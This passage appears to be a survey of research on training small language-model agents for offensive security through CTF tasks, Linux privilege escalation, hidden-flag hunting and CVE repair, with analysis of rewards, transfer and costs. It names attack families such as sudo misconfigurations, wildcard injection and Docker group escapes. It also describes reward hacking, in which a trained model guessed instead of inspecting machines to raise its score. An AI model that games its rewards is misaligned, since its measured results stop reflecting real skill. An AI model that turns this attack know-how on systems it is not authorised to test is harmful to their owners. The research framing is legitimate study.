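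The two projects also used different challenges and gave their agents different kinds of help. Cyber-Zero's simulated runs all came from DeepSeek-V3-0324, but adding a second teacher appears to matter little, since a 32B student trained only on that model's real runs still solved 101 tasks. Cyber-Zero also prompted for deliberate mistakes, whereas agents in real containers make mistakes unprompted. The tests may have differed too, because Cyber-Zero's students made a single attempt at each task.

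Overlap with the benchmarks could also favour CTF-Dojo. For Cyber-Zero, the team excluded every competition that appears in the benchmarks, but for CTF-Dojo they removed three duplicate challenges and kept others from the same competitions. The published list includes 18 challenges from CSAW rounds between 2017 and 2021, a period that NYU CTF Bench covers, and marks nine of them as solved by the teachers. CSAW has far more challenges than the benchmark uses, so these nine may not be test tasks. But the 32B student gained only 11 tasks on that benchmark, so even a few duplicates would matter. The list also includes four challenges from SekaiCTF, one of Cybench's sources, but the teachers solved none of them, so they contributed no training runs.

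A fairer experiment would use the same challenges, teacher, hints and number of runs, and change only whether a container or a language model produced the terminal output. The 150 challenges with matching writeups could be used for this, because the writeups would give the language model the information needed to simulate the terminal.

### Reinforcement learning as future work

Zhuo and colleagues call reinforcement learning "a natural next step", with rewards for capturing the flag or for partial progress. The containers already provide fresh targets and automatic checks. Online training could also use the failed runs, which contributed nothing to the student models. These made up almost 6,900 of an estimated 7,900 attempts.

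Sparse rewards would still limit which challenges were useful. In the hint experiment, Qwen3-32B solved about 113 of the 658 challenges without writeups and 160 with them. The model would probably learn little from GRPO on the remaining 500 or so. Hints could make somewhat more challenges solvable at the start of training, and the team could remove the hints later, as Muzsai and colleagues did in their Random-Crypto curriculum.

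## Privilege escalation: rewards and transfer tested on unseen machines, 2026

In 2026, Normann and colleagues at TU Wien used online reinforcement learning in live containers, a step that CTF-Dojo's team had left for later. They trained their agent on one narrow task, called privilege escalation. The agent starts logged in to a Linux machine as an ordinary user and must become root, the administrator account with full control. Attackers face this task after they have broken into a machine.

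The resulting four-billion-parameter model, PrivEsc-LLM 4B, was first fine-tuned on a stronger model's successful runs (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) and then trained on live machines with a variant of GRPO. Pentest-R1, which came out in 2025, had already used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on an interactive security task in its second stage, although Normann and colleagues say they know of no example earlier than their own.

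Every run puts a new random secret in a file that only root can read. The secret serves as a flag, though it isn't called one, and the agent succeeds if the checker finds it in the agent's output. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for testing whether a password works. If a response uses neither, the scaffold sends a short reminder to act. The team calls each turn a round.

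### Ten families of weakness

Normann and colleagues wrote ten generators, each of which builds machines with one family of weakness:

| Family | What the generator plants |
|---|---|
| Programs with root's rights | An ordinary program that always runs as root |
| Restricted sudo | Permission to run one particular program as root without a password |
| File capabilities | A program with one of root's special powers |
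| Password in history | A password in the record of earlier commands |
| Password in a file | A password in a document or settings file |
| Password reuse | The same password for root and the ordinary user |
| Weak root password | A common, easily guessed password |
| Wildcard injection | A scheduled backup that can mistake file names for instructions |
| Writable scheduled script | A script that root runs regularly and the user can edit |
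| SSH key reuse | A login key on the machine that also opens the root account |

This method, procedural generation, uses a random seed to set the user names, passwords, file locations and other details, so the agent meets the same kind of weakness on many different machines. Each machine also comes with a reference solution, which software uses to confirm that the weakness is exploitable, a check that CTF-Dojo lacked.

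The team chose between training methods using a separate set of generated machines. These held-out machines drew their values from different pools than the training machines, so a model that had only memorised names would fail on them. For example, any of 24 programs could run with root privileges on the training machines, while the held-out machines used three others. Passwords could appear in 24 file locations during training and in three new ones on the held-out machines.

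The final test used a third set, the benchmark from *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), which consists of 12 virtual machines with one flaw each. Normann and colleagues removed the benchmark's passwords, file names, job names and other specific values from the generators. They also scanned every training trajectory and discarded any that contained such a value. They did not use benchmark results to make training decisions.

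Ten of the 12 test machines have weaknesses from the trained families. On the eleventh, the user may run any command as root without a password. No generator produces this weakness, but it is easier to exploit than the restricted version in training. The twelfth has a Docker group escape, a family the team kept out of training. Docker is software for running containers, and it normally runs as root, so a user with permission to control it can gain control of the whole machine.

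The exclusions prevent the model from copying benchmark answers from its training data, but the training still closely matches the test. The team picked the ten families to cover most of the benchmark's weaknesses, and two of the four authors helped create the benchmark. The benchmark's machines have also been public for years, so the original model may have seen descriptions of them before this training began.

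### A teacher without the answers

The student model started as Qwen3 4B, and the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open model. Normann and colleagues collected guided runs, in which the teacher saw the reference solution, and unguided runs, in which it saw only what the student would see. They later removed the reference solution from the training examples. They prepared each set of runs in three versions, with the teacher's full reasoning, with shortened reasoning and with only the commands and outputs.

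Each of the six students trained on 2,000 successful runs, 200 from each family. The team then tested each student in 500 runs on held-out machines and counted how often it became root within 20 rounds:

| Reasoning kept in the examples | Guided teacher | Unguided teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Shortened | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | **73.2%** |

The best student learned from the unguided teacher's full reasoning. This bears on whether runs by a teacher that has read the solution make worse training examples, which CTF-Dojo left open. One likely reason unguided runs worked better is that they include the search for the weakness, with its dead ends and recoveries. Even with the reasoning removed, unguided runs averaged about 7,300 tokens, compared with 3,100 for guided runs, so most of the extra length was commands and output.

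However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden solution, because the team turned on DeepSeek's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, only for the unguided runs. The two sets of "full reasoning" differ both in how much the teacher reasoned and in whether it had the solution. Without any reasoning in the examples, the unguided teacher's advantage was only five points, and with shortened reasoning the guided teacher was slightly ahead. A guided teacher with thinking turned on might have closed some of the gap.

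The table more clearly supports keeping the reasoning. With both teachers, full reasoning produced the best student, and shortening it lost much of the benefit.

### Scoring three attempts

For the second stage, the team compared rewards built from three parts. The outcome reward is +1 for becoming root and −1 for failing. Two efficiency bonuses apply only to successful attempts:

round bonus = 1 − H / 20

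cost bonus = 0.1 × (1 − C / 540)

H is the round in which the agent becomes root, and 20 is the limit on rounds during training. C is the total time, in seconds, spent generating responses and running commands. Each response counts for at most 20 seconds and each command for at most 65, so that one delay on a busy server cannot dominate the score. In a trial before training, nearly all successful attempts finished within about half of the 540 seconds. Neither bonus can fall below zero.

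The reward also included a penalty of 0.05, applied at most once per attempt, for a response that the scaffold could not execute. Unlike Pentest-R1's step rewards, none of these terms gives credit for a command merely because it ran.

Suppose three agents all use the tools correctly. One becomes root in round 4 after 54 seconds, another does so in round 18 after 270 seconds, and the third fails.

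| Reward | Fast success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Outcome and rounds | 1.80 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| Outcome and cost | 1.09 | 1.05 | −1.00 |
| All three | 1.89 | 1.15 | −1.00 |

Every success scores far above every failure, so an agent can't make up for failing by being quick. The two successes differ by 0.70 in round bonus and by only 0.04 in cost bonus.

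That difference matters more as the agent improves. Once all eight attempts at a machine succeed, the outcome reward provides no learning signal. If four are fast and four slow, the round bonus still gives them advantages of +0.35 and −0.35, while the cost bonus gives +0.02 and −0.02. These figures use Normann and colleagues' version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that division, both pairs would become +1 and −1.

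### Success on training machines, failure on new ones

The team trained four models, one per reward, for 1,000 steps each, all starting from the same imitation-trained model. Each training step used 80 attempts, eight per machine. The team tested the models on held-out machines every 100 steps. The starting model succeeded on about 76% of held-out runs, slightly above the 73.2% in the earlier comparison because it came from a different training run.

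| Reward | Best held-out success within 20 rounds | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| Outcome and rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Outcome and cost | 90% | Stayed close to its peak |
| All three | 87% | Fell below outcome only |

With the round bonus, the model lost all its gains on unfamiliar machines, while its success on the training machines stayed high. It had overfitted, maintaining or improving its performance on the training machines by means that did not carry over. The team saw the decline only because it had set aside machines with different values.

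Normann and colleagues interpret the decline as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the reward's designers did not intend. In their view, the bonus favoured short attempts, and the model lost the longer process of trying one approach, seeing it fail and trying another. The results at different round limits fit this interpretation. At its best, the model trained with the round bonus succeeded in 90% of runs within 20 rounds and 90% within 60, so the extra 40 rounds added no successes, while the outcome-only model gained two points from them.

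The reward itself shows why guessing before looking could pay. Suppose a careful agent inspects the machine first and always becomes root in round 12. With the round bonus, it earns 1.4 per attempt. A hasty agent tries likely attacks at once. It becomes root in round 2 with probability p and otherwise never recovers, so it earns an average of

1.9p − (1 − p) = 2.9p − 1.

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.83, so an agent that fails on one machine in six can earn as much reward as one that never fails. With the cost bonus instead, and times of 180 seconds for the careful agent and 30 for the hasty one, guessing has to work 99% of the time to match the careful agent's reward.

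The round bonus also lets an agent try a dozen passwords and programs in one response without an added penalty, since all the commands in a response count as one round. The cost bonus penalizes every command, including those issued together. Such guesses will often be right on the training machines, where values come from pools the model has met many times, but they miss on the held-out machines, and a model that has stopped inspecting the machine has little information for choosing another attack. This explanation fits the pattern of high training success and falling held-out success, but counting the inspection commands the model ran before its first attack, early and late in training, would test it more directly.

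Other research on tool-using agents is mixed on efficiency rewards. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for tool use early in training can discourage exploration and lead a model to avoid tools altogether. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), however, removing the efficiency penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points. That penalty starts only when an agent exceeds a budget of tool calls that grows with the complexity of the task, which leaves room for exploration on hard tasks. Normann and colleagues' round bonus, by contrast, starts shrinking with the first round on every machine.

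*SlimSearcher* (2026), which trained web-search agents, rewards efficiency only when the answer is correct and measures it against the most efficient correct attempt in the batch. The paper presents the correctness condition as a strict safeguard against short, wrong answers. The round bonus had the same condition, and the arithmetic above shows that rewarding speed only in successful attempts can still favor a faster, less reliable strategy.

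The evidence for choosing the cost bonus is weaker than the evidence against the round bonus. Each score in the table comes from 100 runs, so a lead of 90% over 88% is a difference of two runs and could be chance. The fall from 90% to 75% is too large to dismiss as chance, though picking the best of ten checkpoints somewhat inflates any peak. The team broke the tie between rounds and cost by comparing success within 60 rounds and stability.

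The final model comes from step 300, after about 24,000 attempts, which is about three times as many as in Random-Crypto's run and at least 30 times as many as in Pentest-R1's live stage. A team that tested on held-out machines and stopped training at the peak could have reached 90% with either bonus. The cost bonus mainly made the choice of stopping point matter less.

### The test of 120 runs

Each model made ten attempts at each of the 12 benchmark machines, always in a fresh container. The main measure was again success within 20 rounds:

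| Model | Successful runs (of 120) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 49 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 95 | 79.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B, after reinforcement learning | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

These results are from the current version of the paper. The first version reported 95.8% for the trained model and 97.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

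Imitation accounted for 46 of the 63 additional successes and reinforcement learning for the other 17. Reinforcement learning was still important for reliability, because it cut failures from 25 to 8. After imitation, the model succeeded in only five of ten attempts at guessing a weak root password and four of ten at wildcard injection, which requires several exact steps in the right order. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in all ten attempts on both of these machines and on every other machine except Docker.

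A published run on the wildcard machine shows the result of this practice. In the first round, the model ran nine checks together and found a scheduled backup job that ran as root. It read the job's settings in the second round, planted files to mislead the backup program in the third, and had root privileges in the fourth.

All the reinforcement-learning runs began after imitation training, so the experiments do not show how much reinforcement learning alone would have improved the model. Its success rate before imitation was 40.8%, high enough that GRPO would have had some groups with both successes and failures to learn from, unlike Li's model, which scored 350 zeros.

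The small model gained root access within five rounds in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two were almost level at ten rounds, and Claude moved ahead after that. The small model's early lead mostly reflects specialisation, because Normann and colleagues had trained it on these families of weakness with a reward for low cost, while Claude was a general model with no incentive to finish quickly.

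The gains held across different prompts. In a separate check with 240 runs per prompt, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% with detailed instructions to 21.7% with minimal ones, while the trained model's stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. Training seems to have taught the model the procedure that the untrained model needed in its instructions. Every prompt used the same tools and scaffold, so the trained model could still perform worse with an unfamiliar interface.

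Normann and colleagues also point out that their model beats the human score of about 75% on this benchmark. Happe and colleagues obtained that score from one professional with seven years of experience, who had roughly five minutes per machine. The tester solved nine of the 12 machines, and two more after a general hint. The score is a useful reference point but is little evidence of what professionals can do with more time. Of two older automated tools, one solved two machines and the other solved one.

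*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) combined five prompting and system techniques to help models of under about ten billion parameters without training them, and found that the remaining bottleneck was discovering the vulnerability. PrivEsc-LLM 4B, by contrast, could find the vulnerability on the one machine it did not reliably solve, but could not reliably exploit it.

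### The withheld family

All eight failures were on the Docker machine, where the model succeeded in two of ten runs within 20 rounds and three of ten within 60. In every failed run, it found that it could control Docker and issued Docker commands. In most of them, it also became root inside a new container. Root in a container is not automatically root on the host machine, but the model treated it as good progress towards that goal, then repeatedly started containers and checked passwords. In one failed run, it made the host's files available inside the container but never used them to complete the escape.

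The checker gave no credit for any of this because the secret was on the target machine. A looser check that tested only whether the agent had become root somewhere would have counted most of these runs as successes.

The model scored 100 out of 100 on the ten machines that came from families it had trained on but had passwords, names and files it had never seen. This rules out simple memorisation of the training values. It is also stronger evidence of transfer than Random-Crypto offered, because Random-Crypto's test and training problems came from the same generator.

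On the one machine tested from the withheld family, the model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in two of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The imitation-trained model had succeeded in none of ten. This difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that reinforcement learning helped on the withheld family.

Docker's absence from training may not be the only reason the model failed on it. Normann and colleagues suggest that the original four-billion-parameter model lacked the necessary ability, while Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 both solved Docker in all ten runs. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, and here there was little to strengthen. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's size or the missing practice caused the failure, because that would require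 training the model on Docker and seeing whether it still failed.

Testing on one held-out family can show that transfer sometimes fails, but not how often. A better design would train ten models, each with a different one of the ten families left out, and test each model on the family it had not seen. Some families would probably transfer well because they share steps. For example, an agent that has learned to search files for passwords has most of the skills it needs to search the command history for them. The Docker family shares less with the others.

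The overall score of 93.3% also depends on the mix of machines in the test. Only one of the 12 came from a withheld family. If six had, and the model had solved 20% of the attempts on those machines and all the attempts on the rest, it would have scored 60% with the same skills. The 93.3% is a fair estimate for machines with weaknesses like those in training. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that their generators cover common configuration mistakes but miss many rarer ones.

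Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide outside security, with more environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they trained models of three and seven billion parameters in one of five settings, such as online shopping or household tasks, and tested them in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training setting, while the average change across the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within a setting was strong. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%.

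The Docker test falls between these two cases. The shell, tools and goal are the same as in training, and only the weakness is new. Transfer should therefore be better than from shopping to household chores, but two successes in ten are not enough evidence to tell whether it was.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied transfer to unseen environments at Meta, using an eight-billion-parameter model and four environments. As reinforcement learning raised scores in the training environment, scores in unseen environments fell. Imitation training before reinforcement learning protected the skills it covered but harmed performance in environments missing from its examples. Both of PrivEsc-LLM's training stages left out Docker, so its model risked losing performance there.

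Two of the Meta team's remedies apply directly to generated machines. Step-by-step reasoning during training helped preserve performance elsewhere, which is consistent with the advantage of full reasoning in the teacher comparison. Adding a little irrelevant material to what the agent sees also helped. Normann and colleagues' generators, which change names and values, could also add harmless files and settings that look suspicious. An agent trained on such machines would have to check whether a clue is useful, and it would gain less from guessing.

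### What a success costs

Normann and colleagues compare models by the expected cost of one successful escalation,

cost per success = average cost per run / success rate,

with a limit of 20 rounds. An unreliable model therefore pays for its failures. The untrained Qwen3 4B costs twice as much per success as the trained one, although both have the same number of parameters.

| Model | Cost per success |
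|---|---|
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | $0.0021 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | $0.0041 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.0285 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.1759 |

Claude Opus 4.7 thus costs about 82 times as much per success. The two training runs that produced the final model took about 53 GPU-hours and cost $121 at rental prices. Each success with that model saves about 17 cents compared with Claude, so the savings cover the training cost after roughly 700 successes.

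These figures depend on favourable assumptions. The local price is based on a $1,999 graphics card in a $700 computer that is busy half the time for three years, with 16 requests running at once. It includes electricity but not the machines under attack or the software that runs the agent. A company that bought the computer for this purpose alone would need about 16,000 successes to recover its money. The $121 also leaves out the teacher's runs, the search for good settings, the three rejected rewards and all the testing, which together must have used several times as much computing.

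The choice of Claude as the comparison matters even more. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 119 of the 120 runs and costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. PrivEsc-LLM 4B appears to use about 60,000 tokens per run. If the teacher used as many, nearly all of them input, each success would cost just under one cent, and the trained model would need some 18,000 successes to recover its training cost. The teacher probably uses more tokens with its thinking mode on, but the trained model would still save little for anyone able to use the teacher.

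Privacy is the stronger argument for the small model. An organisation that tests its own computers may not want to send passwords and system details to another company, and PrivEsc-LLM 4B runs locally on a single consumer graphics card. For such an organisation, the relevant alternative is Gemma 4 31B, which also runs locally. It costs 5.5 times as much per success and is less reliable on the benchmark as a whole, although it solves the Docker machine every time.

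An attacker would value the same properties, since no provider can refuse requests to a local model or record its use. Normann and colleagues released their code, data and models, and write that "the dual-use risk is real". They trained only on documented configuration mistakes and ran everything in isolated containers. These precautions kept the experiments safe and avoided revealing new attacks, but they do not restrict how others use the released models.

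## unix-ctf: several flags in each container, May 2026

For unix-ctf, Bradway and colleagues had language models invent the tasks and ended up with 155 ways to hide a flag on a Linux machine, whereas people chose and coded the ten families of weakness that PrivEsc-LLM 4B practised on. The agent gets a shell in a container and has to find the flags, without needing to break into anything. The researchers trained two models by online reinforcement learning with GRPO, but first trained one of them to imitate a stronger model's successful runs.

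### Knowing Unix and programming through a terminal

Bradway and colleagues argue that terminal benchmarks mix two skills. One is general programming, in which the agent writes a program and needs the terminal only to run it. The other, which they call Unix competence, is knowledge of features of the operating system, the shell or a file format that have no counterpart in ordinary programming.

Linux lets a user attach extended attributes, for example, which are small named notes stored separately from a file's contents. A file can contain the words "nothing to see here" and carry the flag in an extended attribute. Opening the file, listing the directory in the ordinary way or searching the text of every file won't reveal the flag. The agent has to know that extended attributes exist and request them from the operating system. This is also true in Python, whose function for reading them makes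 the same request.

A language model used this definition to classify the tasks in eight other collections. In most of them, no more than 30% of the tasks tested Unix competence. The definition excludes familiar text and archive tools because a short Python program can do the same work. About a quarter of the 155 techniques in unix-ctf's own library would also be excluded, because they are text tools or simple text encodings, such as picking a column out of a table or the Caesar cipher.

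### From a hiding place to two scripts

Claude Opus 4.7 creates each task from a given technique and flag. It has up to ten turns in a fresh container to hide the flag and write a command that recovers it. Software then checks that searching the disk for the flag's text finds nothing and that the recovery command prints the flag. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites the result as two scripts, one to plant any given flag in any given directory and one to recover it. The software runs both scripts in a fresh directory with a new flag and repeats the checks, which catches scripts that work only with the original flag or location.

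| Stage | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|
| Start | 750 |
| Opus hides a flag | about 712 |
| The search fails and recovery works | about 700 |
| Haiku writes the two scripts | about 693 |
| The scripts work in a fresh directory | 656 (87.5%) |

Removing near-duplicates left 441 versions of the 155 techniques, each with a working solution.

The search only matches the flag as plain text. Every flag begins with "flag{", so its Base64 form begins with the same six characters. An agent that searched the disk for those characters could find some flags without knowing anything about the feature that hid them. Bradway and colleagues print two successful runs by Claude Haiku, and in both the flag was in Base64 inside an ordinary text file. Extending the search to common encodings of the flag would exclude these cases.

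### The comparison with Endless Terminals

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had the language model write much more, including each task's description, its container and the tests that check whether the agent succeeded. The tasks are everyday terminal jobs, such as analysing logs or querying a database. If the container fails its initial tests, the model gets up to three rounds to correct it. The team kept only the 3,255 tasks that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 attempts.

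When Bradway and colleagues reproduced this pipeline for 120 tasks, only 21 (17.5%) passed. 86 failed while the software built the container or validated the tests, and only 13 failed because of the task the model had written. In unix-ctf, the container is prebuilt and debugged, so the model has far less to get wrong. This approach limits the variety of tasks, because every one is a search for a hidden string.

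The fivefold difference in yield also depends on the reproduction. Gandhi and colleagues report that their solvability filter discards about half of the candidates, much less than the reproduction lost, although that figure may exclude containers that failed to build.

A low yield raises the cost of each usable task, but the tasks that survive can still be good training material. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same nine-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on each of 13 datasets. Endless Terminals raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of realistic terminal work, from 20.5% to 28.4%, the third-best result. The best dataset reached 29.6%, a difference that could be noise. Yet when Bradway and colleagues had three language models judge task quality, Endless Terminals averaged 1.9 out of 5 and unix-ctf 3.8. The rubric favoured unusual operating-system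 features, so the scores partly measured how closely a task matched unix-ctf's aims.

### Why each container holds eight flags

For each training container, the generator picks eight techniques and uses each one to plant a new flag. It can also make the container look like one of seven kinds of server, such as a web or mail server, with suitable users, settings and logs. It deletes the planting scripts before the agent starts.

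With a single flag, most early groups of attempts would give GRPO no signal. Several flags make a success more likely. If the agent finds each flag with probability 10%, and the flags are independent, it finds at least one of eight with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

The effect on a group of eight attempts is larger, because the group now has 64 chances to find something:

| Success rate per flag | Groups with no success, one flag planted | Groups with no success, eight flags planted |
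|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |

Eight flags also separate good attempts from better ones, since an agent that finds three scores higher than one that finds two.

The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the flags are not independent. They share a limit of 18 turns, just over two per flag, so turns spent on one are unavailable for the others. Some techniques are also much harder than others. If every attempt finds the same two easy flags and misses the same six hard ones, the attempts differ only in how many turns they took. Bradway and colleagues chose eight flags as a practical number and did not test other numbers.

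### A reward that can favour giving up

The reward for an attempt is

R = 15F − T − W,

where F is the number of flags found, T the number of turns used and W the number of wrong flags submitted. Three flags in 16 turns with one wrong submission earn 45 − 16 − 1 = 28. A useless command earns nothing and costs a turn, so the agent cannot collect points by running harmless commands, as it could in Pentest-R1.

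The per-turn penalty applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas the efficiency bonuses in the privilege-escalation experiments applied only to successes. An agent that searches for 18 turns and finds nothing scores −18, while one that gives up after a single turn scores −1. When no attempt in a group finds a flag, GRPO therefore reinforces the shortest attempts.

This could matter early in training. An agent that uses all 18 turns and finds each flag with probability 10% scores an average of 0.8 × 15 − 18 = −6, which is worse than giving up at once. Using all 18 turns beats giving up only if the agent finds an average of more than 17/15 ≈ 1.13 of the eight flags, or about 14%. The untrained model found 11.6% in a test that gave it 18 turns for each flag, so it probably started below that threshold when it had only 18 turns for all eight. It could still do better by finding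 easy flags quickly and stopping. The team did not compare this formula with others, so a lower turn penalty might have worked better.

### Rotating mastered techniques out

The generator draws from a pool of 50 techniques. After each batch of attempts, it removes the 15 with the highest solve rates and one more at random, then replaces them with the techniques the model has tried least. This is meant to avoid more attempts at tasks the model has mastered. Ivison and colleagues had this problem when training on Endless Terminals. Their model came to solve so many tasks on every attempt that filling a batch with useful groups took up to seven times the minimum number of attempts.

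*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) also describes methods that change the tasks as the agent learns, keeping them near the limit of what it can do. The rule in unix-ctf does this only if the model has mastered the top-ranked techniques. It has no minimum solve rate, so it removes the top 15 even if the model solves them only one time in five. A weak model would then keep losing the few techniques it could learn from, although they may return later. Removing a technique only after the model solves it in, say, 90% of attempts would avoid this.

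Rotation also makes the training reward harder to interpret. Because the easiest techniques keep leaving the pool, the reward could stay flat even while the agent improves.

### Results on held-out techniques

Bradway and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice, each time with 40 batches of 64 attempts. They started once from the original model and once from a version fine-tuned on 492 successful runs by Claude Haiku, which they intended only as practice with the tool-call format. They then tested both final models on InterCode-CTF and on 15 techniques kept out of the GRPO pool, with 15 trials per technique and one flag per container.

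| Model | Highest average training reward in a batch | Held-out techniques (225 trials) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 26 (11.6%) | 23 |
| GRPO from the original model | 1.45 | 62 (27.6%) | 32 |
| GRPO after fine-tuning on format | 27.0 | 98 (43.6%) | 23 |

Both runs improved the model on the held-out techniques by more than random variation in the trials would explain. The team calls this generalisation across families, but many of the 15 techniques closely resemble ones in the training library. For example, the model never practised Zstandard compression, but it could practise three other compression formats. The test also held out one kind of scheduled job and left several others in training. Such techniques are much closer to the training tasks than the Docker escape required of PrivEsc-LLM 4B was to its own. The improvement fits the finding by Xi and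 colleagues that agents generalise well within one environment.

Small samples can exaggerate such gains. On one held-out technique, which involves a time limit, the untrained model solved one of its first eight trials, and the fine-tuned model's success rate appeared to be five times as high. With 30 trials each, the untrained model solved eight and the fine-tuned model solved 20, or 2.5 times as many.

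The 43.6% is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because Bradway and colleagues do not report a score for the model after fine-tuning alone. Much of the gain may have come from imitating the 492 runs. These were complete solutions to tasks from the library, so a model could learn from them where to look as well as how to format a command.

Some of those solutions may have covered the 15 techniques in the test. The team kept these techniques out of GRPO but does not state whether it removed them from the fine-tuning data. One of the two Claude Haiku runs in the paper solves a mail task that is among the 15. The 27.6% is therefore the cleaner evidence of what the model learned from GRPO.

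### The order reverses on InterCode-CTF

On InterCode-CTF, the run with the far higher training reward did no better than the untrained model, while the other run solved nine more tasks. Five of those nine were in forensics, where the score rose from 1 of 15 tasks to 6. Forensics is the category closest to unix-ctf, because both involve finding data in unusual places.

Training changed which tasks the models solved. GRPO from the original model gained 17 tasks and lost eight that the untrained model had solved. The run that began with fine-tuning gained 11 and lost 11, and many of those it lost were simple decoding tasks.

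The nine-task gain could be due to chance. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to eight would occur about one time in nine. The scaffold also made more difference than the training. In EnIGMA+, which allowed 40 turns instead of 20, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 38 of 91 tasks, more than either trained model solved here.

A second external test, with 60 shell tasks from InterCode-Bash, ranked the models similarly. By the usual threshold, the model trained with GRPO from the original model solved 52, the untrained model 48 and the fine-tuned run 42. But one of the three components of the score was zero for every model on every task, which suggests a fault in the scoring setup. No model solved any task by a stricter threshold.

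### Can training reward predict transfer?

The run with the higher training reward did better on held-out techniques but worse on InterCode-CTF. Bradway and colleagues recommend measuring performance on the intended target directly. That is good advice, but their experiment cannot show how often training reward ranks runs incorrectly, because they trained each variant with only one random seed and the techniques appeared in a different random order in each run. Several runs from each starting point would show whether the fine-tuning or luck caused the reversal on InterCode-CTF.

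Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result outside security. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, they trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on customer-service tasks. A run that started from a model trained to imitate an expert reached a higher training reward than a run that started from the original model, but it did no better on held-out tasks. They suggest that imitation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. This could also have happened in unix-ctf, where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same library.

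The experiments by Liu and colleagues at Meta, which used three seeds, make this more plausible. After reinforcement learning on a shopping task, success on a box-pushing puzzle hardly changed in a model without the imitation stage (12.5% to 12.8%). Success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in a model that had imitated examples from other environments but not from the puzzle.

The amount of imitation training may also matter. *WinDOM* (2026), which trained models to locate items on a screen, found that the same GRPO recipe improved or harmed results on unfamiliar tests depending on the length of the supervised stage before it. Starting from a model with less supervised training led to better transfer.

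Imitation does not always cause this problem. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the model used in unix-ctf, on a broader set of terminal tasks before reinforcement learning. Its score on an easier version of Terminal-Bench rose from 5.0% to 9.1% after fine-tuning and to 17.8% after reinforcement learning. They did not run reinforcement learning on that model without fine-tuning it first, so reinforcement learning alone might have scored higher. Fine-tuning the newer Qwen 3.5 on existing datasets lowered its scores by as much as ten points. Whether supervised fine-tuning helps therefore depends on the model and the examples, and a team would have to test training with and without it.

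### The withheld library

Bradway and colleagues published the names of all 155 techniques, six worked examples and a description of the generator, but withheld the library of scripts. Finding hidden data is useful to an attacker who has already entered a machine. They write that the library is "already in active use" in training for offensive security, and argue that releasing it would make similar training sets easier to build. The teams behind PrivEsc-LLM and Cyber-Zero released their code.

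Withholding the scripts probably delays imitators more than it stops them. The published method needs only a prepared container and commercially available models, and seven of every eight attempts produced a working pair of scripts. Without the scripts, outside researchers also cannot repeat the training with more seeds, check the fine-tuning data for held-out techniques or compare unix-ctf with other datasets, as Ivison and colleagues did for Endless Terminals.

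## From single challenges to real vulnerabilities and emulated networks, 2026

The tasks in CTF-Dojo and unix-ctf were made as exercises. In 2026, two teams built training tasks from flaws in software that people use. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone. But an entry is usually just a short description and some links, with no working copy of the vulnerable program and no flag, so the teams had to rebuild the program and find another way to check success.

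### CVE-Factory: repairing published flaws

In February, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, automated this work for tasks in which the agent repairs a flaw instead of exploiting it. The instructions read like a user's bug report. Two tests replace the flag. One checks that the program still works, and the other attempts the attack and passes only if the attack fails:

| | Program works | Attack blocked |
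|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Pass | Fail |
| After the repair | Pass | Pass |

An agent that simply switched the program off would block the attack but fail the first test.

Six language-model agents build each task. The first gathers information from the links, the second writes the instructions, tests and a reference repair, and the third builds the container. The third agent cannot see the tests or the repair, so it cannot fake the expected results. The other three confirm that the flaw is present, that the repair removes it and that the whole package works. Scripts decide whether each check has passed. The process takes 48 minutes per flaw on average, whereas experts report spending five to 24 hours. In a trial on 31 flaws, it succeeded on 90%, while a single agent given the whole job succeeded on none.

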